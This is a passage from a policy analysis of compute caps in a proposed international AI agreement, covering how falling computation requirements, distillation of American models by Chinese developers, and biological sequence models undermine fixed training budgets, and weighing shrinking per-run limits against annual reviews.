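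Some models would fall below even that threshold. Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of genetic data would take 6 × 10²² FLOP. The 758 H100s that a Chinese company can rent without an American licence could finish the run in a little over two days, and 16 H100s could do it in 110 days. MIRI's draft would require approval for this run, but it allows exceptions for medical technology, and many developers would describe a biological model that way. Inspectors would have to judge the training data and the purpose of the model, because they could learn very little from the amount of computation.

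General language models may also help people do dangerous laboratory work. Fist and Khan cite research in which AI models designed working viral genomes and did significantly better than human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. But answering questions is easier than doing the experiments. In a randomised trial published in 2026, help from AI gave laboratory novices no significant benefit on the main measure. The novices used models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about what later models could help novices do. The result also doesn't rule out a benefit too small for the trial to detect.

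### The same budget buys more each year

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, then after t years a fixed budget can produce abilities that would take rᵗ times as much computation today. After three years, this factor is 3³ = 27 if r is 3, and 6³ = 216 if r is 6.

The table applies three rates to an annual budget of 438 million H100-hours. The last two columns show the annual budget needed three years from now to achieve what the full budget achieves today, and the number of H100s that would provide it.

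| Yearly fall in computation needed | Value of a fixed budget after three years | Equivalent budget in three years | H100s running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 16 times | 28 million H100-hours | 3,200 |
| Threefold | 27 times | 16 million H100-hours | 1,850 |
| Sixfold | 216 times | 2 million H100-hours | 230 |

Nobody knows precisely how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) cites an estimate by researchers at MIT and Epoch AI that it halved every eight or nine months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.5- to 2.8-fold fall each year. MIRI uses a threefold annual fall but says more recent data point to a much faster trend. The sixfold rate in the table illustrates a faster trend and is not a measurement. These rates describe general performance, and the computation needed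 for a particular dangerous ability could fall more quickly or more slowly.

The uncertainty matters because the error compounds each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If that requirement falls threefold a year, after three years it will be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still above the 10²⁴ at which MIRI's draft bans training. If it falls sixfold a year, it will be 4.6 × 10²³, and a developer could reach it in a permitted run. MIRI's research restrictions are meant to slow this decline, but inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, and a good idea can spread in a paper or a conversation.

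### Whether caps delay the copies too

Supporters of caps can reply that small models depend on large ones. If a cap delays the first model with a dangerous ability by two years, nobody can distil that ability into a smaller model until then. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on competitors' outputs mainly helps a company with little computing power catch up, and that the company would have to innovate faster than its competitors to overtake them.

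At least one Chinese company seems to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that ByteDance could keep closing the gap by copying Claude but would find it hard to pull ahead that way. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

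The reply works only if the cap covers the developers of the strongest models. US export controls restrict Chinese companies while American models keep improving, so Chinese companies can make up for part of the missing computation by distilling American models. A cap that also slowed American developers would give Chinese companies fewer new abilities to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow its own development with less risk to its lead than many people assume. By the Institute for Progress's figures, halving American computing power would shorten a 13-month lead by about 3.25 months, before counting the effect on distillation.

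But this conclusion holds only if followers can't improve much on what they copy. In programming, they often can, because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers can train on an American model's code and then continue with their own reinforcement learning. Programming is also the skill most useful for attacking software or automating AI research.

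A cap on large training runs would therefore probably delay abilities that no model has yet. It would do much less to limit abilities that published models already have, or to limit biological models that learn directly from sequence data.

### Shrinking the budget on a schedule

If a fixed budget becomes more powerful each year, the obvious remedy is to lower it. The Pacific tuna states likewise planned to review their limits in case vessels began to catch more per day. To offset a threefold yearly gain, an AI agreement would have to cut a budget of 438 million H100-hours to 146 million after one year, 49 million after two and 16 million after three.

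A schedule fixed in advance would probably be wrong. If the parties planned for a threefold gain a year and the true rate were sixfold, the reduced budget would allow eight times as much after three years as the original did at the start. If the true rate were 2.5-fold, it would allow 42% less than the original did, and the parties would have given up more useful computation than they intended.

Harmless users would bear much of the burden. Suppose hospitals, banks and other ordinary users need half the original budget, or 219 million H100-hours, and their software becomes 1.5 times as efficient each year. After three years they could do the same work with 65 million hours. But the whole budget would then be only 16 million hours, so they would have to give up three-quarters of their work even if developers trained no new models. Users whose demand was growing would lose more.

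A government with a shrinking computation budget could still reserve enough chips for one important training run. The cuts could therefore shut down useful services long before they prevented a dangerous run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly says that export controls affect individual training runs less than the wider AI industry.

Lowering the per-run limit would be better targeted than lowering the national budget, because it would affect only people who train models. If the limit fell threefold each year, it would drop from 10²⁶ FLOP to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. Ordinary users could keep running existing models, and the parties could leave the national budget unchanged or reduce it more slowly.

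Even so, the limit would eventually restrict harmless research. MIRI set its reporting threshold at 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. If the threshold for its ban started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would reach 10²² in a little over four years, or in about two and a half if it fell sixfold a year. University laboratories and small companies would then need permission for work they now do without it.

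An annual review would be safer than a fixed schedule. Each year, inspectors could measure how much computation the best methods needed to reach the same scores on a fixed set of tests, and the parties could lower the per-run limit accordingly. Inspectors would need access to developers' unpublished methods. Without it, they would underestimate progress and the parties would set the limit too high. Biological models would need separate tests, because a general model's scores are a poor guide to how little computation a specialised model needs to learn to design a virus.
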